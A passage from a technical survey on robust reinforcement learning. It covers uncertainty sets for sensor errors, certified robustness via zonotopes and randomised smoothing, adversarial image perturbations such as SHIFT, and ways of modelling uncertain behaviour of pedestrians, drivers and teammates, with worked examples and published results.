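This takes 24 midpoints at the 10⁻⁷ precision that Kraske and colleagues used. Finding the worst-case value at each midpoint is the hard part. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length, but they prove that a non-sticky attacker does no better by knowing more than the policy's current memory node. They then split each step in two, so that the state changes before the observation selects the next node. Without the split, the attacker could pick combined probabilities that match no valid observation function. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode, giving the most harmful observations as much probability as the limits allow.

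If the worst-case values are exact, the returned δ is tolerable and within the chosen precision of the largest tolerable δ. The actual programs approximate these values to within 10⁻⁷, so the loss can exceed Δ by about that much. The running time is polynomial for the non-sticky attacker. A sticky attacker must use the same probabilities at every node, so its choices depend on each other and the running time can grow exponentially.

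#### What the numbers look like

Kraske and colleagues applied the non-sticky version to three standard problems. In Tiger, an agent listens to work out which of two doors hides a tiger. In Baby, a carer decides from a baby's crying whether to feed it. In RockSample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks are worth sampling.

| Problem | δ for a 5% loss | δ for a 25% loss | δ for an 85% loss |
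|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| Baby | 0.027 | 0.141 | 0.498 |
| RockSample (5 × 5 grid) | 0.141 | 0.706 | 1 |

An error of 1.5 percentage points in the listening probabilities can reduce the Tiger policy's value by a quarter. For the RockSample policy to lose the same fraction, the error must be almost 50 times as large, and even a completely misleading sensor reduces its value by only 35 percent. A designer who can afford one better sensor would learn more from this table than from the sensors' error rates.

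The analysis can also help choose between policies. Kraske and colleagues compared two policies for inspecting parts, one designed for a machine with 99 percent accuracy and the other for a machine with about 90 percent. Each let through roughly one faulty part in a hundred on the machine it was designed for. For the same share of accepted faulty parts, the second policy tolerated much more measurement error, until that share approached 50 percent.

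The non-sticky version took 31 minutes on the largest RockSample problem, which had 16,385 states. The sticky version took three and a half hours on one with 6,273 states and ran out of memory on a version of Tiger with only 14 states. The two versions often give similar values of δ, so the non-sticky version is usually the sensible choice.

Using one δ for every probability has the same weakness as using a scalar radius. If the policy is sensitive to one label in one state, that label limits δ for all the others, and the result does not show which label is responsible. The assumption that impossible labels stay impossible also excludes some real failures, such as a damaged camera that reports an obstacle where it never did before.

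A designer can compare δ with test data. In a version of the rover problem that includes the route to the corridor, accepting a 20 percent loss of value allows δ = 0.2, so each sensor's accuracy can be as low as 79 percent. Suppose the designer tests each sensor 100 times on each of the two kinds of sand it has to distinguish, and it is right 90 times out of 100 on each. The Clopper–Pearson intervals from the previous section, widened so that all four hold at once with 95 percent confidence, have a lower limit of about 80 percent. The sensors are clearly less accurate than the assumed 99 percent, but this limit is above 79 percent, so the loss of value should stay within 20 percent, provided the sensors are as accurate in the corridor as in the tests.

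## Correlated errors, images and whole episodes

Most of the sets described so far limit the error in each input separately and apply the same limits at every step. Such sets describe the uncertainty poorly when one cause produces errors in several inputs, when the inputs are the pixels of an image, or when an attacker can tamper only a limited amount over a whole episode.

### Errors with a common cause

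Suppose the corridor robot measures the pedestrian's distance every half second, to within 0.05 metres. It takes the distance from the latest reading and calculates the speed from the last two. If e₁ is the error in the earlier reading and e₂ the error in the later one, then

error in distance = e₂
error in speed = (e₁ − e₂)/0.5 = 2e₁ − 2e₂.

The distance can be wrong by up to 0.05 metres and the speed by up to 0.2 metres per second. A box with these radii includes impossible combinations, such as a distance 0.05 too large with a speed 0.2 too high. If the distance is 0.05 too large, e₂ is 0.05, so the error in speed must lie between −0.2 and 0. Impossible combinations make up half the area of the box.

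A zonotope describes the possible errors exactly. It consists of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … with every β between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre. Each vector g, called a generator, defines a line segment, and the zonotope is the sum of these segments. Here the earlier reading contributes g₁ = (0, 0.1) and the later one g₂ = (0.05, −0.1). A box is a zonotope whose generators run along the axes.

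CARRL could use a zonotope with little change. It would subtract |A·g| for each generator g, where A is the vector of slopes, instead of radius × slope for each input.

The box is sometimes no more cautious than the zonotope. The robot's gap in two seconds is y − 2v, and the largest error in this estimate is 0.45 metres with either set, because both include the corner where the robot overestimates the distance and underestimates the speed. These two errors tend to occur together, and both make the gap look larger.

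The difference matters when errors cancel. Suppose the robot wants to drive between two pedestrians and needs a gap of 1 metre. Its camera points slightly to one side, which shifts both pedestrians by the same amount, up to 0.2 metres, and each position has a further error of up to 0.05. The robot measures a gap of 1.3 metres. A box allows each position to be wrong by 0.25, so the gap could be as small as 0.8 metres, and the robot makes a detour. The zonotope has generators (0.2, 0.2), (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05). The first doesn't change the gap, and the other two can reduce it by at most 0.1 metres, to 1.2, so the robot can go through.

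If the errors have no firm limits, an ellipsoid is more suitable. It relies on a covariance matrix Σ, which has the variance of each input's error on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The ellipsoid contains every state s with

(s − ŝ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − ŝ) ≤ r²,

and the amount to subtract from the linear bound is r√(AᵀΣA). The designer can set r with the chi-squared distribution or by conformal prediction, using the square root of the left-hand side as the score.

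If the robot's two distance readings have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the variances are 0.0025 for distance and 0.02 for speed, and the covariance is −0.005. The standard deviation of the predicted gap is then 0.32 metres. Leaving out the covariance would give 0.29 metres, which understates the uncertainty.

Many tracking filters report a covariance matrix, and a calibration run can supply one if it records the errors in all inputs at the same moment. With 11 inputs the matrix has 66 different entries, so a few dozen recorded errors are not enough to estimate it. A zonotope needs a list of the error sources, a limit for each, and the equations the filter uses to propagate them.

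Plotting the calibration errors for two inputs at a time reveals a poor fit. Errors may fall outside the set, leave large parts of it empty, or form a curved cloud that no ellipsoid matches. If Σ is right, the left-hand side of the formula averages n over the measured errors, where n is the number of inputs. A much higher average means the ellipsoid is too small or the errors have a constant bias.

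### Training with sets of observations

Everett and colleagues left open how to handle continuous actions such as motor torques. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use zonotopes to train agents that take continuous actions. Their method builds on DDPG, an algorithm in which one neural network, the actor, outputs an action and another, the critic, estimates that action's Q-value.

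Zonotopes suit neural networks because they record how errors depend on each other. Suppose a layer computes s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂, and the next layer adds the results to get 2s₁. If each input can be wrong by up to 0.1, the output can be wrong by up to 0.2. Bounding each number separately gives an error of 0.2 for each intermediate result and 0.4 for the output, which is twice the true limit. After the first layer, the zonotope has generators (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). The next layer adds the entries of each generator, giving 0.2 and 0, so the output bound is the correct 0.2.

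Training proceeds as follows:

1. Put a box of radius ε around the current state and write it as a zonotope.
2. Pass it through the actor. Linear layers transform the zonotope exactly. At each nonlinear layer, the method encloses the true result in a slightly larger zonotope with extra generators.
3. Execute the action at the centre of the resulting set.
4. Pass the set of states and the set of actions through the critic together to get a set of Q-values.
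5. Train the critic to bring the centre of this set close to the usual target and to keep the set narrow. Train the actor to raise the Q-value at the centre while keeping the sets of actions and Q-values small.

A variant that needs less computation uses sets only in the actor. In both variants, the penalty on size covers every error in the box, whereas training with an attacker covers only the errors the attacker finds.

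Wendl and colleagues then calculated a guaranteed lower bound on each agent's return. In the revised version of their paper, set-trained agents could be verified for radii up to nine times larger than agents trained in other ways. Agents trained against simulated attacks resisted those attacks better than ordinary agents, but their guaranteed returns were no higher. The set-trained agents were also easier to verify with other tools, as these times for a navigation task show.

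| Verification tool | Ordinary agent | Set-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | Failed | 4 s |
| NNV | Failed | 1,903 s |

Using sets in both networks made training three to five times slower than ordinary training, while the faster variant took less than twice as long. That variant gave the best guarantees at large radii but made agents more cautious. One simulated quadrotor, for example, climbed to its target more slowly. The guarantees also require a model of how the system moves, and current tools cannot verify complex simulated robots such as Hopper, so the evidence for those robots comes only from attacks.

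The experiments used boxes as input sets, so they did not test correlated sensor errors. The same calculation works with any generators, including those from the robot's filter. If the guaranteed return is far below the lowest return that attacks can produce, either the enclosing sets are too loose or the attacks are too weak.

### Why a ball around an image fits badly

The meaning of an image depends on patterns of pixels. Suppose a frame of the video game Pong has 84 × 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. The game's ball covers four pixels and is 0.6 brighter than the background, so showing it in the wrong place changes eight pixels by 0.6. An L∞ set with radius 15/255, about 0.06, excludes this error, even though it could make the agent lose the point. The same set allows all 7,056 pixels to change by 0.06, which produces visible noise but leaves the game's ball where it is.

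Raising the radius to 0.6 would include the misplaced ball, but also frames of almost pure noise. The L2 norm does no better, because the misplaced ball has an L2 size of 1.7, while a second ball drawn beside the real one has a size of only 1.2. Any L2 set that includes the plausible error also includes the impossible frame with two balls.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack in a driving simulator, with an L∞ radius of 15/255, that covered the camera image with noticeable noise but left the pedestrians at the crossing in place. Agents that remove such noise before acting can therefore look more robust than they are.

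### Learning the set from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed learning the set from examples. The designer collects pairs of images, one clean and one altered, such as the same scene in clear weather and in fog. A neural network g learns to produce the altered image from the clean image x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code. The set is then

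S(x) = all images g(z, x) with ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

The uncertainty set is still a ball, but in the space of codes. A small change in the code z might thicken the fog over the whole image, which would be a large change in pixels.

Wong and Kolter suggest two checks on pairs held out from training. The first searches for the code that comes closest to reproducing each altered image. A large remaining difference means that the set misses real errors. The second draws codes at random and measures how close the results come to the altered image on average, which shows whether realistic alterations are common or rare in the set.

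They tested the method on image classifiers, using small photographs altered by 12 corruptions such as blur, fog and pixelation. The radii 3.9 and 10.2 are the 50th and 75th percentiles of code size, so even the larger set leaves out about a quarter of the codes.

| Training | Accuracy, clean images | Under attack, ε = 3.9 | Under attack, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
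| With corrupted images added | 90.6% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Against L∞ attacks | 89.7% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Against attacks from the learned set | 94.6% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The classifier in the last row has an advantage, because the test attacks came from the same learned set as the training attacks. But it also did better on the actual corrupted images, classifying 90.3 percent correctly, compared with 87.7 percent for a classifier trained directly on such images.

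For the corridor robot, the pairs could be photographs of the same scene with the lights on and off. The designer can search the codes for the most harmful image and use it for testing or training. An average can hide a failure on one kind of alteration, so the designer should check each kind separately. The designer should also look through random samples for images that no camera would produce.

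### Generating plausible but false images

Fog and poor lighting leave the content of the scene unchanged, so the right action usually stays the same. SHIFT, the attack introduced in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, however, changes the content. An image counts as realistic if it is close to some state that the environment can produce, and it changes the meaning if the nearest such state is not the true one. The set of allowed images does not depend on distance from the true image.

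Two further properties make the change hard to detect. An image is aligned with the history if it could plausibly follow the agent's last few observations, and a sequence is faithful if it stays close to the true states. No attack in the paper achieves all these properties at once. Removing a pedestrian leaves the image close to the true scene but inconsistent with the previous frame. The attacker could instead invent a whole sequence in which the car has already passed the crossing. Each frame would then follow from the last, but a single true image would expose the deception.

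Nobody can list all the states of a complex environment, so SHIFT approximates these definitions. It uses a diffusion model, a network that creates an image by removing noise in many small steps. The model learns from normal play to generate the next frame from recent history. During an attack, SHIFT steers each denoising step towards images that make the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, keeps the result realistic. It learned only from normal frames, so a high reconstruction error suggests an unnatural image.

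The table shows results for Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The agent used its own diffusion model to clean its observations. PGD and PA-AD are attacks whose perturbations stay within an L∞ ball.

| Attack | Reward | Actions changed | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, radius 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 |
| PGD, radius 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 |
| PA-AD, radius 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 6.06 |
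| SHIFT, based on the true history | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 |
| SHIFT, continuing its own false history | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 |

Making the L∞ radius 15 times larger lowered the agent's score by only one point, while SHIFT lowered it much more with images that were more natural by the autoencoder's measure. That comparison slightly favours SHIFT, because SHIFT uses the same kind of autoencoder to improve its images.

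The method needs recordings of normal play and a new diffusion model for each environment. It can find harmful images, but it cannot prove that none exist, because there is no formula for the lowest Q-value over such a set. Stronger steering makes the images less realistic, so a designer should compare the generated images' reconstruction errors with those of normal frames.

A camera alone may not be enough to defend against the whole set. If an attacker can remove a pedestrian from the image without leaving detectable signs, a cautious car has to brake at every crossing that looks empty. A designer who wants to defend against this attack needs a second sensor or protection for the camera's signal.

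### One budget for the whole episode

A radius per step gives the attacker a fresh allowance at every observation. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead set one budget B for the episode:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where δₜ is the error added at step t and the norm is L2. The attacker can save the budget for the moments that matter, such as when the ball in Pong is about to reach the paddle.

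If the error at each of 200 steps has an L2 norm of at most 0.05, the combined L2 norm over the episode is at most 0.71. An episode budget of 0.71 allows all these errors, but it also allows a single error of 0.71 in one observation, 14 times the per-step radius. An episode budget suits an attacker who can tamper only briefly or who risks detection by tampering too much, while a per-step radius suits a misaligned camera, which causes an error at every step.

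#### Randomised smoothing

Kumar and colleagues protect the agent with randomised smoothing, in which the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its observation at every step before choosing an action. If the attacker's error is small compared with the noise, the noisy observations have nearly the same distribution with and without the attack, so the agent's behaviour cannot change much on average.

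Let p be the probability that the smoothed agent succeeds without an attack. Under any attack within the budget, its probability of success is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If p is 90 percent and B equals σ, the guarantee is 61 percent. If B is twice σ, it is only 24 percent.

The proof must cover an attacker who adapts to everything that has happened so far, including the noise. Kumar and colleagues show that such an attacker can do no more damage than one who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation of the least favourable environment. The problem then reduces to comparing two normal distributions whose centres are B apart, so neither the number of steps nor the number of inputs appears in the formula.

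For tasks with a score, the formula applies to the probability of exceeding each possible score, and combining the results gives a lower bound on the average score. The designer needs no access to the network's internals, but must run the smoothed agent many times without an attack. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes for each certificate. On cartpole and a one-point version of Pong, the guaranteed reward under any attack was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under an actual attack. The guarantees were much weaker for a full game of Pong.

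The guarantee applies to the smoothed policy and, as Chen and colleagues point out, not to the original one, so a designer who switches the noise off after certifying the agent loses the guarantee. More noise improves the ratio B/σ but makes the agent's task harder. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, found that too much noise lowered the reward.

Smoothing gives poor guarantees against errors that persist. With the total of 0.71 calculated above and σ = 0.2, a 90 percent success rate under the smoothing noise guarantees a success rate of only 1 percent against such errors. A drop this large means that the budget is too large for the noise, even if the agent does well in tests. The inputs also need comparable units. Using noise with covariance matrix Σ removes this need and makes the budget a limit on the sum of δₜᵀΣ⁻¹δₜ, which measures each step's error as the ellipsoid does.

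#### Bounds on the average and on risk

Other researchers calculate the bound on the return differently. *CROP* (2021) gives lower bounds on the average return and on a chosen percentile of the return. Mu and colleagues find the lowest average return over all distributions of episodes that differ from the unattacked distribution by at most a set amount. Their bounds were higher than Kumar and colleagues', especially for Freeway with large budgets, although the difference shrank as the noise increased. They also cover budgets measured in the L1 norm.

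In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended this approach to agents that should avoid very bad episodes. They replace the average return with

(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], with β below 0.

The agent's value is roughly its average return plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalises unpredictable returns more heavily. If an agent earns 1 in 90 percent of episodes and 0 in the rest, its average return is 0.90, but its value at β = −0.6 is 0.87.

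Let U be exp(β × return), which is large when the return is low. An attacker therefore wants to raise the average of U. The main theorem gives the highest average an attacker can reach, if the attack changes the distribution of episodes by at most ε′:

highest average of U = −max over ξ > 0 and η of ξ × (η − E[φ*(η + ε′ + U/ξ)]).

The function φ defines how to measure the change, and φ* is its convex conjugate. The expectation E uses only episodes without an attack. The theorem replaces a search over all possible distributions with a search for two numbers, ξ and η. Taking the logarithm of the result and dividing by β gives the guaranteed value.

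For an L1 budget ε, the probability of any event changes by at most ε′ = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, which is 0.38 when ε equals σ. In the example, up to 38 percentage points can move from success to failure, leaving a success rate of 52 percent and a value of 0.44. The formula of Kumar and colleagues also applies, because an error's L2 norm never exceeds its L1 norm, and it guarantees a success rate of 61 percent. This simpler formula is therefore better for tasks that end in success or failure.

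Li and colleagues assume that the attacker alters only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' result implies that this assumption loses no generality for L1 and L2 budgets. For Lp budgets with p above 2, spreading the budget over many steps increases the total L2 error, so a bound based on the first step alone could be too high.

They trained agents at different levels of risk aversion and compared the guaranteed bounds. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the bounds rose as β in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The pattern held even when they certified the plain average, which suggests choosing β separately for training and evaluation. However, the noise was only 0.05, while the budgets went up to 1. At a budget of 0.2, a 90 percent success rate would guarantee only 0.3 percent, so the comparisons at large budgets mostly reflect each agent's worst episodes.

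A machine-repair task shows why some risk aversion helps. The machine wears out gradually, and a repair costs 2 before a breakdown and 5 after one. A risk-averse agent repairs earlier, so a small error in its reading of the wear is less likely to delay the repair until the machine breaks down. An agent that is too risk-averse repairs so early that the extra repair costs exceed the savings from avoiding breakdowns.

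## Describing uncertainty about how other agents behave

The sets described so far concern the world at the moment of observation. A corridor robot with a perfect sensor can still hit a pedestrian who suddenly turns round, because the sensor measures only the pedestrian's current position. To guard against this, the designer has to describe a range of ways the pedestrian might behave next.

### How behaviour differs from sensor error

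When two agents share an environment, the next state depends on the actions of both. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability of reaching s′ if the robot takes action a and the pedestrian action b, and let μ(b | s) be the probability that the pedestrian chooses b. The robot then faces the transition probabilities

P_μ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

Unlike a false observation, a pedestrian with a different μ changes these probabilities. Q-values learned among polite pedestrians are therefore wrong among rude ones, even if the robot observes the true state.

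Errors in predicting behaviour also build up over time, because a pedestrian who changes direction gets farther from the predicted path with every step. A position reading that is 0.2 metres off, by contrast, does not change where the pedestrian is, and the next reading may be right. The pedestrian can also respond to the robot, and may go first if it slows down or wait if it speeds up. But two seconds of watching may show whether the pedestrian intends to give way, so the robot can narrow its description of the pedestrian during the encounter.

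In principle, a robust MDP can handle all this if the designer puts every possible μ into the uncertainty set. But the worst-case pedestrian in that set always walks into the robot's path, so the only safe action may be to stay out of the corridor. A useful description therefore has to leave some behaviour out or give it little weight.

### Widening the observation set

Everett and colleagues tried the simplest approach, which was to treat another agent's position as uncertain even though the robot observed it exactly. The robot used CARRL, which takes the action with the highest worst-case Q-value. It moved at 1 metre per second and chose among 11 changes of heading. Its network had been trained among agents that stood still, walked straight to their goals or helped to avoid collisions, but no hostile ones.

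In the test, a collaboration coefficient λ set the other agent's behaviour:

- At λ = 0.5, the agent does half the work of avoiding a collision.
- At λ = 0, it goes straight to its goal and ignores the robot.
- Between 0 and −1, it makes a random draw every second. With probability |λ| it aims at the robot's projected future position, and otherwise it heads straight for its goal.
- At λ = −1, it always aims at the robot.

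An agent with λ = −0.5 therefore has an 87.5 percent chance of aiming at the robot at least once in three draws.

Everett and colleagues ran 100 test cases with five random seeds. More hostile agents caused more collisions, and a larger position radius reduced the number of collisions. The radius that earned the most reward was above zero against every hostile agent and tended to be larger against more hostile agents. With a cooperative agent, the radius made little difference.

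The gain in reward was smaller than in the experiments with false positions, perhaps partly because of the scoring. The robot received 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 if it ran out of time. Avoiding a collision therefore adds 1.25 if the robot then reaches its goal, but only 0.25 if it spends the rest of the episode keeping away from the other agent, so missing one goal through excessive caution loses as much reward as avoiding four collisions this way gains.

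The method works because the Q-values are lower when the other agent is close. A robot that prepares for the closest position in the set stays farther away, so it has more time to turn away when the other agent changes course.

The radius does not, however, measure how likely the set is to contain the true state, because the observations are exact and even a radius of zero always contains it. Nor does a larger radius correspond to a particular range of behaviour. A pedestrian who walks at 1 metre per second and suddenly reverses is 0.2 metres from the straight-line forecast after a tenth of a second and 2 metres from it after one second. Yet in the experiments with false positions, reward fell sharply at radii above about 0.2 metres, and in an example with an obstacle that moved straight ahead, a robot using a radius of 2.0 metres ran away and never reached its goal.

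Even a radius of 2 metres would not represent the reversal properly, because the set only varies where the pedestrian is standing and so cannot include one who is about to turn towards the robot. The Q-value at each point of the set assumes that the pedestrian will behave from then on like the agents in training. The designer should therefore treat the radius as a setting to tune against simulated hostile agents, and tune it again if people move faster or the corridor is narrower.

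### Dividing a behaviour space into hypotheses

Another approach is to list the types of behaviour the robot might meet and keep a belief about which type it is facing. For a car at an intersection, the list might contain "gives way" and "goes first". Bernhard and Knoll (2020) point out in *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage* that such a list misses some behaviours. A driver can give way at many distances, and types learned from recorded traffic may omit emergency braking because it is rare in the data.

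Their robust stochastic Bayesian game covers a continuous range of behaviour instead:

1. Choose a physical quantity b that describes the behaviour, such as the gap another driver wants to keep at the crossing point, and a rule that turns b and the recent history into an action.
2. Set the physical limits of b. All the values between them form the behaviour space.
3. Divide this space into K parts. Each part is one hypothesis, under which the other agent picks a new b at random from that part at every step.
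4. After each observed action, update the belief in every hypothesis.
5. For each of the robot's own actions, find the worst outcome within each part, weight it by the belief in that part, and add up the results.

With one other agent, the robot takes the action a with the highest

Σₖ Pr(part k | history) × [min over the behaviour in part k of Q(a, behaviour)].

Suppose the pedestrian in the corridor will leave the robot a gap of between 0 and 2 metres. As before, driving straight is worth 10 if the gap is at least 0.5 metres and −50 if it is smaller, and the detour is worth 7. If the robot treats the whole range as one part, the worst case for driving straight is −50, so it always takes the detour. With four equal parts, only the lowest contains gaps that lead to a collision. If the robot gives that part probability p, driving straight is worth 10 − 60p, which is better than the detour when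 p is below 5 percent.

The number of parts therefore controls the robot's caution. A pedestrian who always leaves 0.8 metres is harmless, but with only two parts this behaviour shares a part with the collisions, so the robot makes the detour no matter how long it watches. With four parts, it can learn that the gap is between 0.5 and 1 metre and drive on. By driving on, the robot accepts a small probability of the dangerous part, which a pure worst-case rule would not allow.

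The robot plans by simulating many sequences of actions. With eight other agents and ten actions each, there are 100 million combinations at every step, too many to search for the worst one. Bernhard and Knoll let each agent separately pick the action that is worst for the robot. They argue that in short encounters these choices are close to the worst combination, but the search could miss a danger that arises only when two agents act together.

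#### Tests at a crossing and in traffic

The first experiment had nine agents on separate tracks that met at one point, and two agents collided if they reached it at the same step. The behaviour state was the gap each agent wanted to keep from the robot, with limits of −10 and 10. The simulation gave each agent other than the robot its own range of gaps within −5 to 5 and drew a new gap from that range at each step, so some agents clearly gave way while others wavered.

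Over 200 trials, the method had no collisions. With at least eight parts, it reached the goal significantly more often than a planner that had the same hypotheses but averaged over each part instead of taking the worst case. With 16 parts, it succeeded as often as an averaging planner that knew every agent's true range. Planning for the worst case over the whole behaviour space usually ran out of time. A planner that knew each agent's true range but prepared for the worst behaviour in it usually ran out of time too, so even a perfectly accurate set can make a robot too cautious.

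Success fell when there were more than 16 parts. Bernhard and Knoll suspect that the beliefs became unstable because there were so many hypotheses and only a few actions to judge them by.

In the second experiment, a car had to merge into a dense lane within 7.5 seconds. The other drivers differed in five respects, including their desired speed and the distance they kept to the car in front. The planner's hypotheses covered only one or two of these, each divided into 16 parts. It still succeeded about as often as a planner given the true behaviour, though its lead over the averaging planner was marginal. Covering desired speed alone worked best. Adding the distance to the car in front raised the number of hypotheses from 16 to 256 without improving the results.

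A weakness of both experiments is that the simulated agents followed the same rule that the planner used for its hypotheses, and only the values in the rule were unknown. The parts cover every value of b, but not a driver who follows a different rule, such as one who stops in the middle of the crossing to answer the phone. A designer should test the method against agents that do not follow the rule before relying on it.

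### Relaxing caution as the other driver becomes clearer

If a robot learns about another agent during the encounter, a fixed safety margin is too small at the start or unnecessarily large at the end. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, let the margin shrink as the robot becomes surer of the other driver's type. The type is a single number, θ, on a scale from cooperative to aggressive. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements, supplies an estimate of θ and its variance. The "clarity" of the driver's type is

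β = 1/(1 + variance of θ).

The planner considers the worst 5 percent of possible outcomes and requires the average safety margin among them, for example the distance to a collision, to be at least

h + κ(1/β − 1) = h + κ × variance of θ,

where h is the basic margin and κ sets how much uncertainty adds to it. If the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the addition shrinks to a quarter of its size. It shrinks even if the driver turns out to be aggressive, because the planner then predicts aggressive driving and keeps its distance for that reason.

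A penalty for low clarity also leads the planner to favour actions that reveal the other driver's type. At one simulated intersection, the car edged forward, and the other driver's reaction suggested that the driver was aggressive. As clarity rises, the penalty shrinks and the planner shifts to completing the crossing, so it needs no separate rule for when to stop testing the driver.

Wang and colleagues compared the full method with three reduced versions in simulated merging and intersection tasks, under varying levels of sensor noise and driver aggression.

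| Controller | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Tests the driver, margin does not adapt | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Tests the driver, margin adapts | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

The adaptive margin saved more than two seconds compared with the fixed one and raised the success rate, but the collision rate rose from 0.5 to 0.9 percent. A designer who cares only about collisions would keep the fixed margin. The full method's lead over the best competing planner was small. When merging, it collided in six of 500 runs (1.2 percent), compared with seven (1.4 percent) for the other planner.

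The method assumes that a driver's type stays the same throughout the encounter, so the variance of θ can fall but never rise. If a driver yielded at first and then accelerated, the car would already have dropped its extra margin. Letting θ drift slightly in the filter would allow the variance to grow again, but the car would then keep a larger margin around steady drivers. The tests involved only one other vehicle at a time. The planner is also allowed to violate the required margin if it incurs a penalty, so the margin is not guaranteed.

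### Covering partners by the response they need

In teamwork, many differences between partners do not matter. If two people carry a table through a door, one needs to know whether the other will go left or right, but perhaps not how fast the other usually walks. The designer can therefore group partners by the response they require.

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, study agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met. A policy is a best response to a partner if no other policy earns a higher return with that partner. A coverage set is a set of the agent's policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response.

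In one of their tasks, two agents each walk to a corner of a grid, and both receive a reward that depends on the two corners:

| Agent's corner | Partner at A | Partner at B | Partner at C | Partner at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

We can treat the table as a game in which both agents choose a corner at the same time. The best response to a partner who always goes to one corner is to go there too, so the minimum coverage set must contain all four choices. These four are also enough for the infinitely many partners who choose at random. The average reward from each corner is a weighted sum of the numbers in its row, so one of the four corners is always a best response. For example, if a partner goes to C 55 percent of the time and to each other corner 15 percent of the time, going to C earns 6.2 on average,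 A and B earn 5.7, and D earns 3.0, so the best response is the same as for a partner who always chooses C.

The agent can earn much more if it finds out which partner it has. When it knows where its partner is going, it can earn 8 or 10. Against an unknown partner, any fixed choice of corner may earn 0. The highest average the agent can then guarantee is 5.33, by going to A and B with probability one third each and to C and D with probability one sixth each.

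#### Generating partners for training

Larger tasks have too many possible partners to list. L-BRDiv, an algorithm by Rahman and colleagues, trains several pairs of policies together, each consisting of a training partner and a response to it. It maximises the pairs' total return while requiring every policy to do better with its own counterpart than with any other pair's, by at least a small margin. The agent then trains with all the generated partners and learns to recognise which kind it is facing.

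The condition prevents the algorithm from finding the same pair twice. Two older methods, BRDiv and LIPO, instead reward high returns within pairs and penalise high returns between pairs, using a fixed weight. In the game with four corners, they score two copies of A and two of B higher than four different corners. The returns within pairs add up to 40 instead of 36, and the returns between pairs add up to 40 instead of 48. Both differences favour the duplicates, so they score higher whatever the weight. An agent trained with those partners never learns to meet anyone at C or D.

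L-BRDiv was the only one of the three methods to find all four corners, and its agents earned significantly more reward with 15 kinds of unfamiliar partner. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect three objects in the same order, it found four or five of the six possible orders. In a version of the corner task that gave no reward when the agents chose different corners, all three methods found the full set and BRDiv's agents did slightly better. Rahman and colleagues set the number of pairs to the number of conventions they knew each task had. A designer would rarely know this number, and with too few pairs, some partners have no best response.

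A minimum coverage set guarantees that a good response exists, but the agent may not find it in time. In these experiments, the agent had to identify its partner mainly from the rewards at the end of each episode, so it needed several episodes with the same partner. That suits a robot that works with the same colleague all day, but not one that passes a stranger in a corridor and has only a few seconds and one attempt.

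### Bounded deviations from an expected policy

Sometimes the designer knows how the other agents are supposed to behave, for example because they are robots from the same fleet. The uncertainty then concerns faults, interference and occasional odd decisions. The actual policy can be written as

(1 − ε) × expected policy + ε × deviating policy.

At each decision, the agent follows the deviating policy with probability ε. The hostile agents in Everett and colleagues' work followed this rule, deciding once per second with ε equal to |λ|.

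Here ε acts as a radius. If a pedestrian normally leaves enough room but may deviate in the most harmful way with probability ε, driving straight is worth 10 − 60ε, and the robot should make the detour if ε is above 5 percent. The threshold is the same as in the four-part example, but ε stays fixed as the robot watches the pedestrian, while the robot's belief in a dangerous hypothesis can fall.

The value of ε is hard to interpret without the time between decisions and the number of agents. If the pedestrian makes four decisions on the way to the robot and ε = 0.05, the chance of at least one deviation is 19 percent. In a team of ten with ε = 0.1, at least one member deviates in 65 percent of steps.

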